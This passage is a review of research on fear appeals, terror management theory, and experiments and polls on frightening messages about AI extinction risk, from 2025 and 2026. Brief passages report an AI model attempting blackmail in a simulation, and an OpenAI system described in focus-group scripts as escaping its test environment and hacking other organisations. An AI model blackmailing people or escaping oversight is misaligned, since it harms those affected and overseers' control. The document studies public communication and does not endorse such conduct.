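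Individual experiments have produced conflicting results on whether the effect of threat depends on efficacy. In Wong and Cappella's experiment on antismoking messages, more threat had no effect on intentions when efficacy was low (−0.01) and a large effect when it was high (0.81). In a much smaller experiment by Ordoñana and colleagues, threat had about the same effect without an efficacy message (0.59) as with one (0.52).

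According to *Change of risk behaviour in young people*, Kok and colleagues later made a similar complaint, arguing that studies of frightening pictures on cigarette packets ignored whether smokers felt able to quit. Several other researchers replied that this was a one-sided reading of the evidence.

Evidence on behaviour is still scarce. A 2024 review, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, covered 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. In that study, people who saw a frightening flipchart about tetanus were no more likely to get the vaccine than people who saw a plain one.

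### Fear and hope about climate change

Climate change is a closer match to AI than smoking is, because one person's actions hardly affect the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.24 for messages about the environment or society, but from only 13 samples.

The best-known argument against frightening people about the climate comes from O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole (2009), in *"Fear Won't Do It"*. They asked people in Britain about images of climate change and found that dramatic images, such as disasters, got people's attention and made the issue seem important, but also made it seem distant and left people feeling unable to do anything. Images of everyday solutions made people feel more able to act but made the problem seem less important. The study was small and measured what people reported feeling, not what they did afterwards.

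*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test of 11 ways to encourage people to act on climate change, with 59,440 participants in 63 countries. One was a set of gloomy facts meant to arouse negative emotion. These facts increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media the most, by 12.1%. But writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased support for climate policy the most, by 2.6%. None of the 11 approaches got people to do more of an optional, tedious task that paid for real trees, and several got them to do less.

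Hopeful messages are not a reliable alternative to fear appeals. Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, found that good news about carbon emissions lowered people's sense of risk and their distress, and motivated them less than bad news did. In surveys of young people in Sweden, Ojala (2012) found that those whose hope came from trusting that they and others could help did more for the environment, while those whose hope came from playing down the problem did less. This fits Witte's model, since hopeful news should encourage action when it raises efficacy by showing that a remedy works, but not when it lowers the perceived threat by showing that the problem is shrinking.

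None of this shows whether fear can keep people engaged for years, because researchers usually measure its effects within minutes. In *Appealing to Fear*, 194 samples had outcomes measured on the same day and only 27 more than two weeks later. The later effects were no weaker on average, but they mostly concerned people's own health, which people have a lasting reason to care about.

### Do reminders of death make people defensive?

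Critics of extinction messages sometimes appeal to terror management theory. The theory holds that people are unusual among animals in knowing they will die, and that they control the resulting terror by feeling like valued members of a culture that will outlast them. Reminding people of death should therefore make them defend their culture's values and turn against anyone who criticises those values. If so, talk of human extinction might make people cling to their existing views instead of considering the warning.

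*Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) describes the usual experiment. Some participants write about their own death, while others write about something like dental pain. Everyone then does an unrelated task for a few minutes because, according to the theory, people push thoughts of death away at first and become defensive only later. Finally, American participants might rate the writer of an essay that criticises the United States. If the theory is right, those who wrote about death will like the writer less.

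An early meta-analysis of 277 experiments found a sizeable average effect, a correlation of .35, but large replications have mostly failed. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2019) repeated a classic version of the experiment with about 2,200 people in 21 laboratories and could not reproduce the effect, even in laboratories that followed the original researchers' advice. The groups differed by 0.07 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17).

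Defenders of the theory objected that the replication team had departed from its own published plan by including laboratories with too few participants. When they excluded those laboratories, they found a significant effect. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues then analysed the data under 45 combinations of rules about whom to include (*Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*), and most of the analyses favoured no effect.

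Sætrevik and Sjåstad, in *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, also failed to find the effect among 101 Norwegians or 784 Americans. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*, examined the narrower claim that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm is on their minds. The average effect was 0.34, but correcting for probable publication bias and flexible data analysis lowered the estimates to between −0.36 and 0.15.

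The writing task does put death on people's minds, though only slightly. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) tested 3,447 students at 22 laboratories, some of whom completed words such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffee" or "coffin". Those who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six, than those who had written about dental pain. They also produced more of these words immediately than after a delay, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. Defenders of the theory could still argue that such a weak reminder of death is not a fair test.

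In one of the five failed studies by Treger and colleagues, 47 people wrote about all human life suddenly ending. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of people who wrote about dental pain or about losing all their friends and family. With so few people, the study could have missed a moderate effect, but it doesn't support the warning about extinction messages.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the theory on fear appeals themselves, 89 of which mentioned death, and found no support for its predictions. Messages that mentioned death while asking people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning, had a slightly negative average effect (−0.11), but the estimate was too uncertain to show that they backfired.

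Even if the theory were right, it would not give a clear reason to avoid talking about extinction, because it predicts that people will defend whatever they already value. A reader who identifies with technological progress might reject a warning about AI, but one who thinks humans should stay in charge of their own affairs might support it more strongly.

### What counts as efficacy when the threat is AI?

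Individuals have no way to protect themselves from a superintelligent AI as they can from the sun with sunscreen, and giving up chatbots would not make them safer from a takeover. Almost any reduction in the danger has to come from laws, treaties or company decisions, so individuals can help only by voting, protesting, donating, working on the problem or persuading others.

Most people know that they can write to a politician (self-efficacy), but they may doubt that writing would help (response efficacy). They may doubt that public pressure would produce a strong law, that other countries would follow, or that the rules would work. Witte's model would put someone with these doubts close to despair if they also thought the threat was grave. As with aviation, though, a person might feel fairly safe if they trusted the institutions responsible. Efficacy messages about AI probably need to show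 that governments can control it and that enough other people are pushing them to.

How a warning states the odds can also affect efficacy. "We will probably all die" leaves the reader with nothing to do. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is at least as frightening, but the word "if" implies a remedy, which is not to build it. A reader who thinks governments could enforce a ban might respond very differently from one who thinks somebody will build it anyway.

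Witte describes a similar problem after the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, when European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll of people living near two French nuclear sites, only 11% wanted information about the risk of an accident, while 40% wanted to know what would protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation. People worried about AI may likewise want to hear more about plans for preventing and responding to harm than about its probability.

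The model fits AI badly in how it treats protest. Witte counts angry protest against a nuclear plant as fear control, a way of coping with fear without reducing the danger. But protest may be the most useful thing an ordinary person can do about a hazard that only collective action can reduce. A researcher who recorded anger at AI companies as a rejection of the message could therefore conclude that the message had failed when it had worked.

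Researchers using the model also tend to treat rejection of a warning as denial. That is reasonable for smoking, which is known to kill. But someone who decides that a warning about AI is exaggerated may just find the argument weak. Researchers could distinguish the two by giving such people evidence that a remedy would work, but no new evidence about the danger. A reasonable person's estimate of the risk should then fall or stay the same. If people's estimates rose instead, they had probably been playing down the danger because it seemed hopeless.

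### Predictions for experiments on AI

The model and the evidence from other topics suggest several results to look for when researchers test frightening messages about AI:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Fear raises support for action more when the message includes a believable remedy | The remedy makes no difference, or works just as well without the fear |
| Without a remedy, a frightening message has a weak positive effect on average | It clearly lowers support on average |
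| People who think nothing can stop AI respond by avoiding the subject or playing down the danger | They respond much like everyone else |
| Horror imagery adds little to a message that is already alarming | It clearly increases or reduces support |
| Fear does more for signing a petition than for months of volunteering | It affects both equally |
| Mentioning extinction causes no special backlash, even after a delay | People become more defensive than they do after equally alarming messages about other harms |

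Support for regulation in a survey is a fairly easy test for a frightening message to pass. People can tick a box with no effort and without believing that their own actions will help, so fear might increase support even among those who feel powerless. Measuring donations, letters and attendance at meetings would test the model better.

Testing the top row of the table would take a large experiment. Averages from health research suggest that a remedy might raise the effect of fear from 0.21 to 0.43 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, researchers would need about 650 people in each of four groups, or 2,600 in all. The average sample in *Appealing to Fear* had 110 people.

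## Experiments with frightening messages about AI

Researchers have also tested messages about AI directly, so we don't have to infer everything from messages about cancer and climate change. In most of these studies, people read a headline, an article or a short argument, then say how likely they think a catastrophe is, how they feel about a policy, or which message would get them to act. Some studies vary the content of the message, and a few vary its tone or the pictures beside it.

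### Headlines about extinction

The largest test is Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as an existential threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

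The headlines varied in content, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone consistent. This removes the difference between tabloid and broadsheet styles, though news that AI might wipe out humanity is still alarming.

They wanted to test the complaint, which Lennard and others still make, that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. These are the effects of the extinction headlines, with p-values that Hoes and Gilardi adjusted because they were testing many hypotheses:

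| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
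| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results about immediate harms (the −0.42) suggests distraction, and it did not recur in the third experiment. People in every group still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. The distraction complaint therefore looks wrong about the public, at least in the minutes after reading. It could still be right about journalists or legislators, who have limited time and must choose what to work on.

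The top rows are hard to interpret because the "capability" question asked how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each harm. Someone could give a high rating because they expect a catastrophe, or because they think AI could cause one but probably won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed the problem after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but their clearest result still comes from the original question.

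The same headlines also seem to have had about half the effect, relative to the length of the scale, when people answered from 1 to 10 instead of from 1 to 5. A rise of 0.25 is about 6% of the distance from 1 to 5, while a rise of 0.31 is about 3% of the distance from 1 to 10.

Longer texts can shift opinion more than this. In May 2024, another team gave about 1,700 Americans a mock news article of roughly 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI, and compared them with people who had read only a definition. The article on risks, which covered things like medical errors and surveillance, lowered expectations of how AI would affect jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points on a seven-point scale, twice as much as the article on benefits raised them. It also raised support for federal regulation by 0.21 points, while the article on benefits did not lower it. But these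 were one-sided articles full of claims, so the results show the effect of content, and it is unsurprising that people expected more harm after reading a list of possible harms.

### Fear, hope and a mixture

In an experiment for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna Roniger tried to vary the emotion that readers felt. Roniger wrote three articles and randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of them or to be in a control group. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The fear article covered only the risks. The hope article described promising work on reducing them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

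The fear article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. On a seven-point scale, 9% of those who read the fear article gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. The share of fear-article readers who gave it the lowest rating was a third of the share in the control group. Roniger also asked how likely an existential catastrophe was within five and ten years, and the groups' answers differed in the same way. This is some of the most direct evidence that a frightening article about AI can raise the probability people give to catastrophe.

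The fear article also produced the most support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Roniger asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. All three articles raised support for this above the control group's level. The hope article had the highest average, but the differences between the three articles were too small to be reliable.

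According to Roniger, the hope article did well partly because its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work, and partly because readers rated it as more credible than the fear article. Feeling hopeful does not seem to have been the reason. Readers who felt more fear tended to support regulation more.

Witte's model predicts that a threat with a believable remedy will work better than a threat alone. The mixed article, which comes closest to a threat with a remedy, did not clearly outperform the fear article on regulation. This is only weak evidence against the model, because with about 300 readers per article, the experiment had at best a three in four chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in health research (0.22 standard deviations).

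The hope and fear articles also differed in more than emotion, as Roniger accepts. Readers of the hope article learned that people were working on the problem, which is a good reason to worry less. Roniger calls some of the findings exploratory. The dissertation tested many things without firm hypotheses, so its results are best treated as leads for a larger experiment.

### Changing only the picture or the wording

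One experiment did vary images separately from words. In March 2020, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. Some also read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. Beside the text, people saw one of these:

- no picture
- an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
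- two real robots that looked slightly human
- film villains, namely a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, a murderous robot from a Marvel film

That made 16 groups. Everyone then said how much they supported developing, funding and banning AI. The researchers combined these answers into a score from 0 (strongly against AI) to 4 (strongly for it).

The pictures made no clear difference on their own (p = 0.25), but their effect depended on the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the villains next to the sentence about the end of humanity. Everyone who read that sentence averaged 2.41, so those who read it without the villains must have averaged about 2.48. Among people who read that sentence, the villains therefore seem to have lowered support by about a quarter of a point, or 0.28 standard deviations.

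This result is the best available evidence that horror imagery has an effect of its own. It also goes against the guess, drawn from health research, that frightening pictures add little to an already alarming message. I don't put much weight on the size of the effect, because this was the lowest of 16 averages, and the lowest is usually low partly by luck.

 

The pictures also convey some information, since anyone who recognises Skynet remembers what it did in the films. The questions were about support for AI, not danger, so a person could want less AI after seeing a Terminator without changing their estimate of the odds of catastrophe.

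Horror stories about AI also tend to describe it as if it were a person. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such wording affects how people see AI. They had 718 Americans with no background in computing read one of two versions of a seven- or eight-page text about language models or recommendation systems. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

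Before and after reading, people answered questions on topics such as loss of control, safety testing and AI replacing human workers. For 12 of the 13 outcomes, the data favoured the hypothesis that the human-like wording made no difference, and the result for the other was inconclusive. This test isolates the effect of tone much better than Roniger's, but the tone was mild. The original articles were neutral explainers, and calling a recommendation system a "smart engine" is very different from using horror imagery to describe it.

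Vividness has had a small effect on concern. Tabi Ward and colleagues, in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, wrote short stories about harms such as deepfakes, biased facial recognition and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each story had a version about one victim and a version that gave statistics. Among 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, every story raised concern, and the versions about one victim raised it by 0.06 points more on the concern scale (p = 0.016).

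Ward and colleagues advise people who want to raise concern to tell vivid stories. A gap of 0.06 is weak evidence for that advice, especially since the well-known finding about Rokia, the hungry girl, did not replicate. The two versions also contained different information, because readers can't tell from a story about one person's ordeal how common such ordeals are.

Clark (2025) used a cleaner design to study another topic. In three experiments with 847 people, Clark changed only the background music and title graphics in neutral news video about homelessness. Both affected viewers' emotions and attitudes, and sad music or red titles slightly shifted their support for housing policies. Researchers could do the same with an interview about AI risk, using an ordinary soundtrack for half the viewers and a horror soundtrack for the rest.

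### Before and after a warning

Some researchers ask people the same questions before and after a warning, without a comparison group. Hou and colleagues did this with another 97 participants, who read what the researchers called the Doomsday packet. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a news report on Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a simulation in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive.

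Readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report these results as Bayes factors, which measure how many times more likely the data are if views changed than if they didn't. The factor was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing. The result was inconclusive for loss of control, a topic covered at length in the packet.

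The result on safety testing is weaker than it looks from the factor of 37. The questions on that topic were different before and after, and everyone got them in the same order, so some of the change may have come from the questions. The shift on the question about society is more convincing because that question was the same both times. Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more than style, which fits their results, but the packet differed from the neutral articles in both substance and style.

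Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. They gave their p(doom), assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The change depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

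| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

One other person had heard nothing about it before. The pattern makes sense because an argument can only be new to someone who hasn't heard it. But two people account for the whole fall among the experts, and the averages are rough because people chose from seven ranges and Kestin and Soares used the middle of each. Someone who moved from 59% to 61% would count as having moved from 50% to 70%.

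The event can't show what caused the change. There was no control group, the speaker helped write the study, and people who have just heard a talk may feel some pressure to agree with it, even in an anonymous poll. Nearly a third of those who answered the first survey are missing from the results and may have been less impressed. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book with that title, and half of them began with estimates that most people would find very high.

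There is one small hint that fear was not the main cause. Lerner and Keltner associate fear with feeling uncertain, but at Harvard the people whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident in them. This fits persuasion by argument somewhat better than fright, though it would also fit an audience reassured that others agreed.

Short written arguments have moved people much less. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes an informal poll in which about 500 Americans gave their p(doom), read one of eleven arguments and gave it again. The average started at 24% and rose by about 1.3 percentage points. Most people (65%) didn't change their answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it.

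Those last figures show how much people's answers can move in both directions when they are asked twice. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Although it was among the worst at raising readers' estimates, they rated it the third most compelling argument that AI threatened humanity, so such ratings evidently don't mean much in this kind of poll.

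In an earlier round, AI Impacts had listed counterarguments below each argument. Of the 40 people who took part, 21 lowered their estimates and 7 raised them. Support theory predicts something like this, since the counterarguments remind people of ways a catastrophe might not happen. In the main round, the arguments that raised estimates most were about human affairs getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change. Arguments that compared AI to a second species had less effect. This is some evidence against the view that AI has to seem like a monster before people will worry, but the poll was too informal to settle the question.

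The weakest design is to ask people afterwards whether they have changed their minds. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of people said that one three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned. People are not very good at remembering what they thought even a few minutes earlier, and asking them about a change encourages them to report one.

### Asking people which message would move them

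Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that extinction messages fail, in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Using a method called maximum difference scaling, they asked each person 15 questions. Each question showed four messages, and the person picked the most and least compelling, with actions like signing a petition in mind.

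Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

The method only ranks messages against each other, so it can't show whether any of them works. Suppose 10% of people would sign a petition after reading nothing, 14% after a message about extinction and 20% after one about jobs. The extinction message would raise signatures by two fifths but still rank below the jobs message. One of the 18 messages would also have ranked first even if none of them had any effect.

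People were also predicting what would move them, and they may be wrong about that. Nobody in the test had to sign anything.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly with terror management theory, but their ranking doesn't fit this well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, and they did better than messages about inequality. A simpler explanation is that people already know what a weapon is and what losing a job is like, while extinction by AI is hard to picture. Trippenbach and colleagues also make this point, and acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of these psychological mechanisms operates when people respond to messages about AI.

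The test varied the messages' content and used no pictures, so it provides little evidence about horror. But one message on mental health had an eerie quality. Its speaker said that AI had been a good therapist until it "made me doubt what's even real anymore". This message scored so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme. People picked the other two mental health messages as best about as often as they picked them as worst.

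A real incident may persuade people who dismiss predictions. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The argument in the first round was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

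In the second round, the researchers replaced the warnings with an account of an incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An OpenAI system had escaped from its test environment and hacked other organisations. Most participants hadn't heard of this, and many were horrified. Catastrophe no longer seemed implausible to them. Engagious describes the persuasive effect as sizable but gives no figures.

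The fact that horrified participants involved no monster. Their reaction fits Taylor and Uchida's account of horror better than Carroll's, because the incident contradicted what people thought AI systems could do. The incident is also strong evidence about AI, so people who learned of it had good reason to take the danger more seriously. Participants then brought up *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and other films, but the script had mentioned science fiction and Hollywood, which may have prompted them.

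The researchers had also rewritten the script between the two rounds, dropping an argument that AI makes people dumber and adding one that it is dehumanizing. A fair test would randomly assign similar people to hear about the incident or the warnings during the same week.

### Why it is hard to separate fear from information

A frightening article nearly always contains reasons to be frightened, so a rise in its readers' p(doom) could come from the reasons, the fear or both.

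Some researchers try to separate the two afterwards with mediation analysis. They ask readers how afraid they felt and then work through three steps:

1. They estimate how much the article raised fear. Say it was 0.8 points.
2. Among people who read the same article, they estimate how much higher the risk rating is for each extra point of fear. Say it is 0.5 points.
3. They multiply the two. Here, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 points of the article's effect on the risk rating supposedly went through fear.

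The problem with the second step is that the researchers randomly assigned the article but not the fear. Suppose 100 people read an article, and its argument convinces 30 of them. Those 30 raise their estimate of catastrophe from 5% to 25% and become frightened because of what they now believe. The other 70 change neither their estimates nor their feelings. Fear and the higher estimate are perfectly correlated, so the analysis would attribute the whole increase to fear. But the 30 would still have said 25% if someone had calmed them down.

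This applies to Roniger's finding that fear was the main mechanism and to Ward and colleagues' finding that vividness explained the effect of their stories. Both explanations could be right, but the statistics can't establish either one.

Measuring emotion before the judgment helps only a little. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, had 868 Germans read an article that stressed either the progress AI might bring or its risks. They measured fear right after the article, before people talked to a chatbot and rated it, so a bad conversation with the chatbot can't have caused the fear. Progress articles produced less fear, and less fearful people rated the chatbot more favourably. But people who already distrusted AI might have both felt more afraid after the article and given the chatbot lower ratings. Silva Luna and colleagues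 also warn that their experiments were probably too small to detect weak indirect effects.

A better experiment would vary the argument and the presentation independently. Half the participants would read a good argument that people could lose control of AI, and half would read a description of AI with no argument. Within each half, some would see the text on a plain page and others with a horror image. If the image raised p(doom) even among participants who read no argument, the argument could not be responsible for that increase.

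A frightening image of AI might change people's probability estimates through the information it conveys, such as the idea that an AI could have a body and weapons. To test this, researchers could give another group the same information in plain words, without the image. If both groups gave the same estimates, horror would not be needed to explain the change. No experiment of this kind on AI seems to have measured probability estimates.

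To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, an experiment needs about 1,570 people in each. With five groups, it would need nearly 8,000 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

### Can fear persuade people if extinction messages fail?

Roniger found that frightening articles raised perceived risk and support for two policies, compared with no article. Trippenbach and colleagues compared extinction with jobs and children as topics, asked what would make people act, and concluded that talking about extinction doesn't work. These findings conflict much less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons and measured different outcomes.

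People can believe in a danger and still do nothing about it. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll in which 27% of American voters said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. Another message that raised p(doom) might change very little for voters who already think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher. They may need a reason to think they can do something, as Witte's model suggests, or they may have more urgent problems.

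Support for policy may not depend much on p(doom) either. In the first round of focus groups, participants backed all six policies that Engagious described, such as incident reporting and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. When most people already support a policy, a frightening message can't raise support much. At the Harvard event, for example, 93% of people agreed beforehand that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterward.

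A pause is more costly and more controversial than incident reporting, and someone who isn't worried about catastrophe has less reason to want one. This may be why Roniger's fear article was the most effective at building support for a pause but not for regulation. If so, fear should matter most for drastic policies, such as a ban on superintelligent AI, and least for ones that people would accept anyway.

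The policies people ask for after reading a message also matter. A parent who signs a petition after reading about chatbots and children may want age limits, which would do nothing to prevent an AI takeover. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public pressure over everyday harms will lead to broader rules, such as safety testing before release and independent audits, but they admit that the pressure could produce only parental controls. A message about extinction might recruit fewer people but still produce more support for policies that address extinction risk. To find out, researchers would have to show people different messages, ask them all about the same list of policies, and check a few months later who was still writing to their representatives.

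## Opinion polls: public fear of AI in 2025 and 2026

Between a quarter and three quarters of Americans, depending on the question, expect AI to wipe out humanity or worry that it might. Message experiments measure how an article affects its readers within minutes. Opinion polls cover whole countries and include people with years of exposure to films, news and chatbots, but they can't show which of these produced people's answers.

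### "Concerned", "likely" and "afraid"

Questions about concern tend to get the highest percentages. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll published on 30 September, 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% could honestly say they were concerned, because the outcome would be so bad.

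A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, in a discussion titled *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, noted that answers to an older question from the polling firm YouGov may mix probability with severity. Some people may report how worried they are based on how unlikely they think extinction is, and others based on how terrible it would be, and nobody can separate the two afterwards.

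In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, and 41% were concerned. AI is a technology, so the broader question should get at least as many worried answers. Opinion may have changed in the three years between the polls, but support theory predicts a gap in this direction, because naming AI brings a particular danger to mind.

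Questions about likelihood also produced different results. In the October 2025 poll by Yahoo/YouGov (2025), 53% of adults thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In the poll that Jain reported in June 2026, 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The true figure is unlikely to have halved in eight months. The two polls covered different populations and used different wording, and Yahoo/YouGov did not offer "not sure" as an answer to this question.

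King's College London (2026) found that 41% of people in Britain agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI". The statement is not about a particular threat, so they may have been thinking of extinction, losing their jobs or fraud.

| Date | Who answered | What the pollster asked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% |
| 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 US adults | Likely that AI will destroy humanity (Yahoo/YouGov) | 53% |
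| March 2026 | US adults | Concerned that a technology will end the human race (YouGov) | 41% |
| 16–22 April 2026 | 2,000 people in the UK | Afraid of AI (King's College London) | 41% |
| 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 US voters | Likely that AI will cause human extinction (Jain) | 27% |
| September 2026 | US adults | Concerned that AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University) | 73% |

People mostly choose mild words when they can select which ones describe their feelings about AI. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans to select every word that described their feelings about advances in AI. The options included "cautious", which 54% picked, "concerned" (47%) and "skeptical" (38%), none of which necessarily implies dread.

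News outlets often report such answers as stronger emotions. In mid-September 2026, several covered a Politico poll on whether AI might destroy humanity. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) wrote only of risk, and reported that about two thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate one. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), apparently about the same poll, changed seeing a risk into fearing it. Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) went further, and its headline alone would badly mislead readers about what the respondents had said.

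### Answers that don't fit together

The 53% in the Yahoo/YouGov poll comes from a list of five predictions. Respondents rated how likely each was to come true "at some point in the future":

| Prediction | Very likely | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence | 22% | 61% |
| AI will be able to do any intellectual task a human can | 22% | 64% |
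| AI will help solve problems like curing cancer | 15% | 60% |
| AI will become too intellectually advanced for humans to control | 25% | 63% |
| AI will destroy humanity | 20% | 53% |

The first and fourth predictions are very hard to believe at the same time. Since 61% called one likely and 63% the other, at least 24% must have called both likely. Some of them probably went down the list choosing "somewhat likely" because each prediction sounded plausible, as people often do with long lists.

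Another question in the poll gives a second reason for doubt. When asked whether AI's effect on humanity would be mostly positive or mostly negative, only 47% chose "mostly negative". So at least 6% thought AI would probably destroy humanity but did not call its effect mostly negative.

The 20% who answered "very likely" are a safer estimate of how many people firmly expect a catastrophe, though even they might have meant one a thousand years from now. More people thought AI was very likely to destroy humanity than thought it was very likely to help with problems like curing cancer, a difference that a habit of agreeing with everything would not produce.

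### How warnings reach the public

Few people have watched an AI system do something dangerous, so most of what they know about the danger comes from others. In 1988, Roger Kasperson, Ortwin Renn, Paul Slovic and colleagues proposed a general account of how this happens, the social amplification of risk:

1. An accident, a discovery or a warning produces information about a danger.
2. Scientists, journalists, officials and friends pass on some of the information, drop the rest and add their own interpretations.
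3. The public reacts to the version that arrives.
4. Those reactions have consequences of their own, such as lawsuits, boycotts and new laws, which then become news.

The standard example of amplification is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. It killed nobody at the time and probably caused few later deaths, if any, but it led to much stricter regulation and stronger opposition to nuclear power. The same process can also make a danger seem smaller, as happened with radon. Amplification is appropriate when a serious danger has gone unnoticed, so the term doesn't imply exaggeration.

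Neri and Cozman (2020) applied this account to AI in *The Role of Experts in the Public Perception of Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, using Twitter posts from 2007 to 2018. They found that Twitter users who connected AI with risk mostly meant existential risk, and that this connection became popular from the last quarter of 2014. Neri and Cozman traced it to public statements by experts, not to any disaster.

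The timing fits two famous warnings. In October 2014, Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon", and that December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Neither was an AI researcher, so they were experts only in a loose sense. Musk used horror imagery while Hawking spoke plainly, but the warnings came too close together to tell which had more influence.

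The study is good evidence that warnings can draw public attention to a danger without an accident. It can't show that warnings matter more than accidents, because there was no large AI disaster in those years to compare them with. People who post on Twitter also differ from the general public, and someone can post about a warning to mock it.

### Before and after September 2026

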